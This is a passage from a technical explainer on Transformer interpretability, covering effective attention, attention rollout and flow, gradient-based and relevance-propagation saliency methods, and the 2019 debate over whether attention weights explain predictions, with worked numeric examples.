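The proof doesn't show that the alternative weights look different from the original ones. If z is negative for some token, that token's weight limits how far the weights can move in the direction of z. In a sharply focused head, most weights are close to zero, so many of the alternatives may be almost identical to the original. Brunner and colleagues note that if one token has all the weight, there may be no alternative.

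### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting the weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. Only the second part, which they call effective attention, affects the output.

In the one-dimensional example, effective attention is the output divided by 1² + 2² + 3² = 14 and multiplied by each value in turn. Both sets of weights give the same result:

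(2.0 / 14) × (1, 2, 3) = (0.14, 0.29, 0.43)

These numbers still produce an output of 2.0, but their ranking follows the values, not the weights. The third token ranks highest, although the first set of weights gives it only a third as much as the middle token. Effective attention would be the same even if the head gave 99% of its weight to the middle token and 0.5% to each of the others.

With 64 dimensions, effective attention can reflect much more of the original weights. But it depends on them only through the output, so two sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention. Effective attention describes the output in terms of the available tokens, and where the null space is large, it can differ greatly from what the head matched.

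Effective attention also doesn't measure contribution. With the first set of weights, the middle token contributes 1.2 of the output of 2.0, yet effective attention ranks it second. The effective attention values sum to only 0.86, and in other cases some are negative. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may contain useful information.

### The peaks on [SEP] and punctuation

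Brunner and colleagues calculated effective attention in BERT-base for the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to the ordinary weights, as the proof predicts. For longer texts, the correlation between the two fell steadily as length increased.

The averages also changed, losing the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Brunner and colleagues conclude that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output. This agrees with the norm-based analysis, in which [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights.

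However, effective attention doesn't always remove a weight that has little effect. Suppose a one-dimensional head gives a weight of 0.9 to [SEP], which has a value of 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 to a noun, which has a value of 1. The effective attention is about 0.001 for [SEP] and 0.109 for the noun. If the head also has a second dimension, in which [SEP] has a value of 0.01 and the noun has 0, the two tokens leave no null space. Effective attention then equals the ordinary weights, so [SEP] gets 0.9 even though it still contributes almost nothing. In the same way, a [SEP] peak that disappears in a text of 128 tokens would remain in a text of 60, even if the head had equally little effect in both.

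Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. The ordinary weights were mostly on [CLS], on [SEP] and close to the diagonal. In the effective attention, the weights on [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared, and a link stood out between the verb "make" and a "them" 48 positions away. They see this as a sign that the null space can hide meaningful interactions, but warn against concluding much from one example. The link may also not reflect what the head attends to, because effective attention can be large for a token with very little ordinary weight.

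### Effective attention in fine-tuned models

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the idea on more data by repeating the analysis of Kovaleva and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks, calculated effective attention for the resulting models, and sorted the maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier. In the table, "striped" combines the vertical class with the vertical-plus-diagonal class.

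| Task | Striped, ordinary | Striped, effective | Block, ordinary | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 43.1% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC | 46.7% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI | 43.1% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| STS-B | 37.3% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| SST-2 | 17.6% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

On four of the tasks, most of the stripes disappeared and blocks took their place. SST-2, the only task with single sentences, hardly changed. (Four of the five ordinary percentages for QNLI are the same as for RTE, which may be a copying error.)

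Sun and Marasović take the extra blocks as a sign that effective attention shows more of the features that matter for the task, but the method itself could also produce these blocks. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives a particular output, and minimising that sum favours many moderate weights over a few large ones. The classifier had also learned from ordinary attention maps, which never contain negative numbers, while effective attention can.

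The size of the change is surprising for MRPC, because the pairs Brunner and colleagues took from it averaged 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should be identical for texts that short. Padding could explain the change. Programs often extend short texts to a fixed length with empty tokens, and the maximum here was 128. If the calculation included the padding, T would have 128 rows, and effective attention could move weight onto tokens that the head ignores completely.

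Sun and Marasović also looked at what [CLS] attends to in the last layer. Effective attention gave less weight to [SEP] and punctuation and more to nouns, pronouns and verbs, although [SEP] stayed dominant on SST-2. The weight from [CLS] to itself didn't fall, unlike in the layer-4 example, and neither did the weight from other words to [CLS].

This result also seems to conflict with the norm-based analysis, which found small contributions from [CLS]. Sun and Marasović do not resolve the difference. Fine-tuning may explain it, since they studied models that had learned to make predictions from [CLS], while the norm-based analysis used a pre-trained model. The two measures can also give different results for the same head, because a token with a short vector keeps its effective attention if no combination of the other tokens' vectors can replace its own.

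### What the weights still show

The model computes one set of weights for each text, so nobody needs to infer them from the output. The proof therefore limits what we can learn from the weights about the output, but not about how the head matched its queries with its keys.

Suppose the three tokens in the one-dimensional example have keys of 0, 1 and 0. A query of 1.10 gives the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and a query of −0.69 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The middle token is the best match for the first query and the worst match for the second. The weights correctly show this difference, although the output is 2.0 both times.

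The proof does not undermine the finding that direct objects attend to their verbs in head 8-10, because that finding describes matching. But if the text is long enough, it does undermine a claim that an object's vector changes in a particular way because of the large weight on its verb. Pascual and colleagues similarly argue that attention weights are a sound guide to what a head does locally, as long as nobody uses them to explain the model's decisions. Their further claim that the weights "precisely represent the information flow within the heads" is too strong, since a large weight on a short vector moves very little information.

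Whether the proof applies also depends on the length of the texts a study used. Clark and colleagues surveyed Wikipedia segments, most of which have 128 tokens, well inside the affected range. They also cut the documents for their coreference test at 128 tokens, but the newspaper sentences in their grammar test are usually much shorter. Pascual and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, so no other weights can give exactly the same output as long as the vectors in T are independent.

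### Whether a head could produce the alternatives

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof doesn't account for how a head computes its weights. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so its full table of scores can't have a rank above 64. An alternative set of weights is valid only if some table of scores with rank 64 or less could produce it.

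They tested this on a small single-layer encoder they had trained to classify film reviews. For each sampled review, which had 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 random alternatives that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. They then worked backwards to the scores. Every alternative needed a score matrix with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This shows that the head can't produce most of the alternatives, but it doesn't rule out all of them. A random search would miss the exceptions because a random table almost always has the highest rank it can, but there are probably many. Suppose we change all the keys slightly. Restoring the output at one position means correcting 64 independent numbers, and we can adjust the 64 numbers in that position's query, so this should usually be possible. With 66 or more tokens, many such changes to the keys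 would alter the weights. However, the head would need different learned matrices to produce these queries and keys, and matrices that give the same output for one text would probably not do so for others.

Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable, and they still say that ordinary weights tend not to be unique. Their more complete solution gives each head value vectors of 512 numbers. In their one-layer encoder, this removed the null space for film reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten classification datasets stayed about the same or improved.

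### Effective weights that sum to 1

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposed a variant called efficient attention. It removes only changes that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the remaining weights always sum to 1. In the one-dimensional example, both sets of weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The result can include negative numbers, so it is not always a probability distribution. With the same values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) become (−0.09, 0.33, 0.76). Naim and Asher also claim to prove that the result is never negative, but this example disproves that.

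Their experiments tested attention models simpler than BERT on four text classification datasets. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, but this follows from the algebra, since the replacement is designed to keep the output the same. Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant and rejected it because it keeps parts of the weights that don't affect the output.

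### Keeping only the largest weights

Despite this proof, attention weights can help identify which tokens a model needs. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested this on nine decoders with up to 24 billion parameters. In every head and at every position, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, keeping the weights of a relatively small set of tokens left the models' predictions close to normal. Keeping random sets of the same size did much more damage.

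This is compatible with the proof, which concerns changes to the weights that cancel out. Setting weights to zero usually changes the output, and changes it more when the weights are large. Ranking tokens by weight multiplied by the length of the value vector clearly helped in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in most of the other models.

Dropping tokens changes a head's output partly because the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. When Mudarisov and colleagues scaled those weights back up to sum to 1, some models needed far fewer tokens to keep the output close to the original. They explain this with an extreme case in which all the value vectors are identical. Any weights that sum to 1 then give the same output, so one token is enough after rescaling. Without rescaling, the head needs many tokens, even though they all carry the same information.

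## Tracing one prediction back to the input words

Suppose a developer wants to know which words led a BERT-base model fine-tuned on film reviews to label "A warm, funny film." as positive. Attention weights describe a single head, but the prediction depends on all 144 heads, the feed-forward blocks and the output layer. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that saliency methods suit this purpose better than attention weights. Most saliency methods follow the computation from the input embeddings to the prediction, while an attention weight shows what happens at one point in between. Bastings and Filippova had developers in mind, who need scores that are faithful to the model and care less about whether they look sensible.

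BERT splits the review into eight tokens: [CLS], "a", "warm", the comma, "funny", "film", the period and [SEP]. The output layer turns the final vector of [CLS] into two raw scores, called logits, one for each label, and softmax turns these into probabilities. If d is the positive logit minus the negative one, the probability of "positive" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and its slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. When the model is confident, a word can therefore have a strong influence on d and almost none on p, so it is usually better to explain a logit or a difference between logits.

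### A model in which either word is enough

A very small function can stand in for BERT here:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "warm" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be the same for "funny". The output f(x₁, x₂) is 1 if the review contains either word or both, and 0 if it contains neither. This review contains both, so the methods have to explain f(1, 1) = 1.

### Gradients, sensitivity and saliency

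The simplest score is the length of the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding:

sᵢ = ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖

The score requires one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. Bastings and Filippova point out that this takes one line of code in a framework like TensorFlow. The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

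Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

sᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

This score can be positive or negative and takes the same amount of computation. Bastings and Filippova use the two scores to distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output responds to a change in the input, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. For example, the function 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ has gradients of 3 and 0.5, so its output is more sensitive to x₁. But at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, x₁ contributes 0.3 and x₂ contributes 1.0, so x₂ has the higher saliency.

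In the two-word model, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap of 1. A small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. This flatness is called saturation. BERT's output is rarely perfectly flat, but a strongly positive review could have small gradients at the words that made it positive.

Gradients in deep models are also noisy, as Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out, and gradient times input inherits this noise.

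### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, which Suzuki and colleagues used within single layers, deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a path. For the whole model, with m small steps from a baseline input b to the real input x, the score is

sᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ ∇f(bᵢ + (k/m)(xᵢ − bᵢ)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

The formula shows only token i, but all the tokens move together. With a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 until the inputs reach 0.5, where their sum hits the cap, and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 0.5, so each word gets a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline. In general, the scores sum to this difference if there are enough steps.

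With ten steps, four fall below 0.5 and one falls exactly on it, where the gradient is undefined. Each word's score is then 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the gradient the software uses at that point. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass, so greater accuracy takes more time.

The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps. If the baseline were (0.5, 0.5), the sum would be at the cap from the start, and both words would get 0. For BERT, common baselines are vectors of zeros or the embedding of the mask token, but neither is obviously neutral. A fine-tuned classifier may never have received a text made only of masks, and its output for one could lean towards "positive". If that output were 0.8 and the output for the review 3.0, the scores would add up to only 2.2, the difference between them. The inputs between the baseline and the review are also blends of embeddings that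 don't correspond to any text.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left the method out of their comparison partly for this reason. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct scores, so the baseline can't be tuned to match them.

### Occlusion and redundancy

Occlusion removes one token at a time and measures the change in the output:

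sᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

Some versions delete the word or replace it with another token instead. The method needs no gradients, but it takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each token, so nine passes for this review and 129 for a text of 128 tokens. As with the deleted punctuation, the output may change merely because the altered text is unlike the training data.

In the two-word model, occlusion gives both "warm" and "funny" a score of 0, because removing either word leaves the other, which keeps the output at 1. The gradient is also 0 for both words, but that is due to saturation, while the occlusion scores are 0 because the words are redundant. In a one-word model with the function min(1, 2x₁), the gradient at x₁ = 1 would still be 0 because of the cap, but occlusion would give the word a score of 1, because no other word could replace it.

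Like two attention heads that can replace each other, these two words matter despite the zeros, because removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. Testing every pair of tokens would reveal this, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for eight tokens to 8,128 for 128 tokens.

A single score per word also can't show whether the function needs both words or only one. Integrated gradients gives the same scores of 0.5 for the function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which needs both words to reach 1, while the original function needs only one. Bastings and Filippova mention an extension of integrated gradients that scores pairs of features.

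Still, giving each word 0.5 is a reasonable way to share the credit. Suppose we add the words one at a time. The first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word adds 0.5 on average across the two possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, and perturbation methods such as SHAP estimate it for larger models.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes its value back through the model, one layer at a time. The amount that arrives at a number inside the model, or at an input, is its relevance. In a layer that computes zⱼ by adding up inputs xᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢⱼ, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added:

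Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)) Rⱼ

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A function that acts on each number separately, such as the cap in the two-word model, passes each output's relevance back to its input unchanged.

Suppose a network adds the inputs from two words, x₁ = x₂ = 1, to get z = 2, and then caps z at 1. The output's relevance of 1 passes unchanged to z. Each word supplied half of z, so each gets a relevance of 0.5. The method needs no baseline and takes one forward and one backward pass.

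The result depends on how the network computes its output, though. Another network could compute the same function with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0:

min(1, z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

This holds whenever z is not negative. At z = 2 the two parts are 2 and 1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The first part passes 1 to each word. In the second part, z − 1 is the sum of 1 from each word and −1 from the constant, so each word gets −1 and the constant gets 1. In total, both words get 0 and the constant gets all the relevance. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 for either network, because it uses only the gradients of the function.

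LRP aims for conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer sum to the output. Biases, the constant terms in a network, complicate this because they absorb relevance that then never reaches the words. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as preserved in the biases, but they also mention that it could be shared equally among a layer's inputs. In the ReLU network, that would bring both words back to 0.5.

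### Attention rollout and attention flow

A different approach starts from the attention weights and follows them down through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this. Both average the attention maps of all the heads in a layer into one table W. The residual connection also carries each position's own vector upwards, so they mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

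A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of content that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds the results across all paths, which is equivalent to multiplying the tables of successive layers.

Here is an example with two layers and three tokens. The weights are invented, and the lists follow the order [CLS], "warm", "funny".

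| Layer and updated position | Attention weights | After adding the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "warm" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Layer 1, "funny" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The rollout score of "funny" for [CLS] adds up three paths, one through each position in the middle:

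0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.23

The same calculation gives 0.25 for "warm" and 0.52 for [CLS] itself. In layer 2, [CLS] attends three times as much to "warm" as to "funny", but the two words' rollout scores are almost equal because layer 1 had already mixed much of "funny" into the vector at "warm".

Attention flow treats the entries of A as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow that can run from [CLS] at the top to one input token. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "funny", the three paths carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.5 in total. "Warm" also gets 0.5 and [CLS] gets 0.8. These scores don't sum to 1, because the method calculates the flow to each token separately.

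With more layers, paths share connections, and finding the largest flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. (The rollout formula fits a single starting position such as [CLS].) For 12 layers and 128 tokens, the formulas give about 200,000 for rollout and 39 billion for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments because it was too slow. The paper's own method scores each head with LRP, combines the scores with gradients and removes negative contributions, so its result depends on the chosen label.

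### What rollout leaves out

Neither rollout nor flow uses the classifier's output layer, so swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" there would not change the scores. Both methods also ignore the value vectors, so a large weight on [SEP] counts in full even when [SEP] adds almost nothing. They leave out the feed-forward blocks too. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of the simplifying assumptions, and add that in decoders both methods favour the first tokens unless the user corrects for it.

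The equal share for the residual connection is also far from what happens in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that, under this assumption, 48.6% of a position's new content would come from other positions on average, but they measured only 18.8%. If the heads in the example supplied 20% instead of 50%, the rollout scores would be 0.136 for "warm" and 0.085 for "funny", so "warm" would lead by a factor of 1.6 instead of nearly tying. The assumption has an even larger effect over twelve layers, because the part that rises through the residual connections alone would be 0.5¹², or about 0.02%.

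Later methods put some of the missing parts back. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two from 2022 that still multiply the tables but fill them with better measures of each position's contribution. GlobEnc uses the lengths of the vectors that positions contribute, and includes both residual connections and both layer normalisations in each layer. ALTI measures how close each contributed vector is to the block's output, because its designers found vector lengths unreliable. Both methods still leave out the feed-forward blocks and the output layer.

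They also reduce each contribution to a single number before combining layers, so contributions that would cancel as vectors add up as scores instead.

DecompX avoids this by carrying the vectors themselves. It writes each hidden vector as a sum with one part for every input token,

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

and passes every part through the attention heads, residual connections, layer normalisations and feed-forward blocks. The non-linear function in a feed-forward block is the difficult step, because its output for a sum isn't the sum of its outputs. Modarressi and colleagues replace it with a straight line through zero whose slope is the function's output divided by its input. In the two-word model the slope is 1/2, so each word's part of 1 becomes 0.5.

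DecompX distributes the biases over the tokens, then passes each token's part of the [CLS] vector through the output layer. Each token then has a positive or negative score for each label, and the scores for a label sum to its logit. In one example from MNLI, GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words "or bolted", although the model had predicted that one sentence follows from the other. DecompX's scores indicate that these words mattered for the label "contradiction".

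The method needs a lot of memory. With 128 tokens, it stores 128 × 128 = 16,384 parts at each layer instead of 128 vectors. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a word's influence on where a head attends.

### Relevance propagation through attention

LRP was designed for image classifiers, and its standard rules don't cover attention or layer normalisation well. Voita and colleagues adapted it to the Transformer to rank attention heads, so they stopped at the layer they were studying instead of continuing to the input words.

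Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the LRP view to find out where gradient times input goes wrong in these models. One problem is layer normalisation. For an input with variance Var, it passes back only this fraction of the relevance:

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

Gradient times input measures how the output responds to scaling a vector, but scaling a vector hardly changes its normalised version. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, scaling it up by 1% changes the normalised version by about a millionth of 1%. BERT normalises each input embedding, the sum of the word, position and segment vectors, before layer 1. Applying gradient times input to that sum therefore gives every token a score close to zero. Taking the gradient for the word vector alone, before the model adds the other two, avoids this cancellation.

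The other problem is that a word affects a head's output both through its value and through the attention weights. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, is the relevance to share out.

| Method | Relevance to the weight | Relevance to the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ali and colleagues' rule | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

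Gradient times input counts the product twice. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights, and the number that layer normalisation divides by, as constants. They tell the software not to compute gradients for these quantities, then run gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer. Their method traced the prediction for one positive SST-2 review mainly to "best" and "virtues", two words much like "warm" and "funny" in "A warm, funny film."

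They also used it to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed reviews most strongly towards "positive", and "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that pushed them towards "negative". Using real sentences avoids artificial templates that might confuse the model. It doesn't show how the prediction for a review would change if only the name were different, so swapping names would be a useful check.

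Treating the attention weights as constants means that queries and keys get no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues therefore divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. This matches the Shapley value, since neither factor produces anything if the other is zero. The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax. If sᵢ is the weight for score xᵢ, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance that arrives at that weight, their rule is

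Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the larger weight, its score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. AttnLRP treats the rest as absorbed by a bias, which Achtibat and colleagues justify by noting that softmax produces positive weights even when all the scores are zero. With scores of 8 and 0, the larger score receives only 0.003. Hardly any relevance therefore reaches the queries and keys when the softmax is saturated, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues noted in gradients.

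A single backward pass also gives relevance scores for units inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used this on Phi-1.5, a decoder that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant feed-forward neurons, in layer 17, responds most strongly to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Because they made both changes together, this example can't show how much the cold neuron mattered by itself.

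### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Arras and colleagues found a simpler way to compute AttnLRP, by changing how the software calculates a few gradients and then multiplying the gradient by the input. On BERT-base this was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original program. They also studied ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI that divides up the logit for a predicted token but doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to earlier words. They did not apply it to BERT because BERT's layer normalisation comes after each block instead of before it, which would require a substantial redesign of the algorithm.

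BERT adds a position vector to each word's own vector, so some of the relevance at an input embedding belongs to the position vector. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) introduces rules that carry relevance to the position encodings and keeps the existing rules for other parts of the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new models. Its program follows the graph of basic operations that the software records for computing gradients, so it doesn't need separate rules for each model design.

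Work from 2026 mostly applies AttnLRP to new questions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study large language models' mistakes, tracing the difference between two tokens' logits back through every layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the relevances while a model is running to reduce false statements by models that process both images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a similar calculation to models that forecast numbers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns the scores by optimisation and compares its method with AttnLRP and others.

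LRP and occlusion (also called leave-one-out) can still disagree. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies this disagreement, which doesn't have to mean that either method is broken. In the two-word model, LRP can give each word 0.5 for its share of the output, while occlusion gives each word 0 because removing that word alone doesn't change the output.

### What each method attributes, and at what cost

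In the table, n is the number of tokens, d the number of layers and m the number of steps. The last column gives each word's score in the two-word model, where the method applies.

| Method | What it attributes | To what | Cost | Score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Response of one output to small changes | Tokens or hidden units | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 |
| Gradient times input | The same response, multiplied by the input | Tokens or hidden units | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 |
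| Integrated gradients | Difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline | Tokens | m forward and m backward passes | 0.5 from a zero baseline |
| Occlusion | Change in the output without one token | Tokens | n + 1 forward passes | 0 |
| Attention rollout | Averaged attention, for no particular label | Tokens | 1 forward pass, then about dn² steps | – |
| Attention flow | Averaged attention, for no particular label | Tokens | 1 forward pass, then up to about d²n⁴ steps | – |
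| GlobEnc and ALTI | Content of a final vector, for no particular label | Tokens | 1 forward pass, plus a contribution for each pair of positions in every layer | – |
| DecompX | The logits of all labels | Tokens | 1 extended forward pass with n vectors per position | 0.5 |
| LRP with Ali and colleagues' rules | One logit or a difference between logits | Tokens and hidden units, but not queries or keys | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.5, or 0 in the ReLU network |
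| AttnLRP | One logit or a difference between logits | Tokens and hidden units, including queries and keys | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.5, or 0 in the ReLU network |

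## How attention and saliency methods fare in tests

Two saliency methods can give the same word quite different scores, and an attention map may differ from both. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real prediction, so researchers test explanations indirectly, for example by removing the words that score highest or by training a model to rely on words they chose in advance. The dispute over such explanations began in 2019 with attention weights, mostly in models much simpler than BERT.

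### Attention in recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs. These are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running summary, so the hidden vector at each word also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. With two labels, the prediction is

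ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜvₜ), where vₜ = θ · hₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden vector at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ contains the weights of the output layer, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare attention with the absolute value of gradient times input, holding the attention weights fixed. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ, with a range where the two labels differ.

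| Task | Average length in words | Bidirectional LSTM | Model that processes each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 19 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 179 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 67 | −0.02 | 0.68 |

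Agreement is better in the last column partly because of how the gradient score is calculated. In that column's model, a word affects only its own hidden vector, so its gradient score is its attention weight αₜ multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. In the LSTM, a word also affects the hidden vectors at other positions, so the attention weights at those positions also enter its score.

The values for the LSTM are hard to interpret. Suppose two rankings agree completely on the most important share s of the words and order the rest at random. The random pairs cancel out on average, which leaves

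τ ≈ 1 − (1 − s)²

A τ of 0.34 then requires s = 0.19, or three to four words in a 19-word review. The two methods could therefore agree on every word that matters and still have a low τ. But this can't explain the values close to zero, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

They also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had most of the attention. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed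 the prediction, probably because a few words in the record reveal the diagnosis.

Such weights are unsurprising because each word enters the prediction through the single number vₜ, as in the one-dimensional head with values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights for a 179-word review can change in 178 independent ways without changing their sum, and 177 of these also leave the prediction unchanged.

### Removing the most attended items

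In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden vectors that matter, regardless of which words those vectors came from. In classifiers with five or ten labels, they set some weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1.

In one test of recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest attention weight changed the label more often than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Several sentences may each have been enough to identify the topic or rating.

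Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models whose hidden vectors included context, the gradient ranking changed the label in fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

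The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates how the decision responds to a change in a weight, and the test changes those weights. The comparison still shows that the weights alone omit important information. The gradient also depends on the vector that each weight multiplies, as does the gradient in Clark and colleagues' check on [SEP].

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them. A search that treats each text separately can find weights that no trained model would produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised the same objection to the proof about BERT's heads.

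Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the LSTMs needed their attention weights by training versions with equal attention weights. On two news tasks the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped these tasks as unsuitable for the debate. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. For texts without a diabetes diagnosis, the attention weights varied a lot between these models, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for this task less striking.

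Another test used an LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
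| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. However, the LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they could also reveal its conclusion. If the LSTM gives more weight to positive words whenever it has identified a review as positive, the simple model only has to detect the sentiment of those words.

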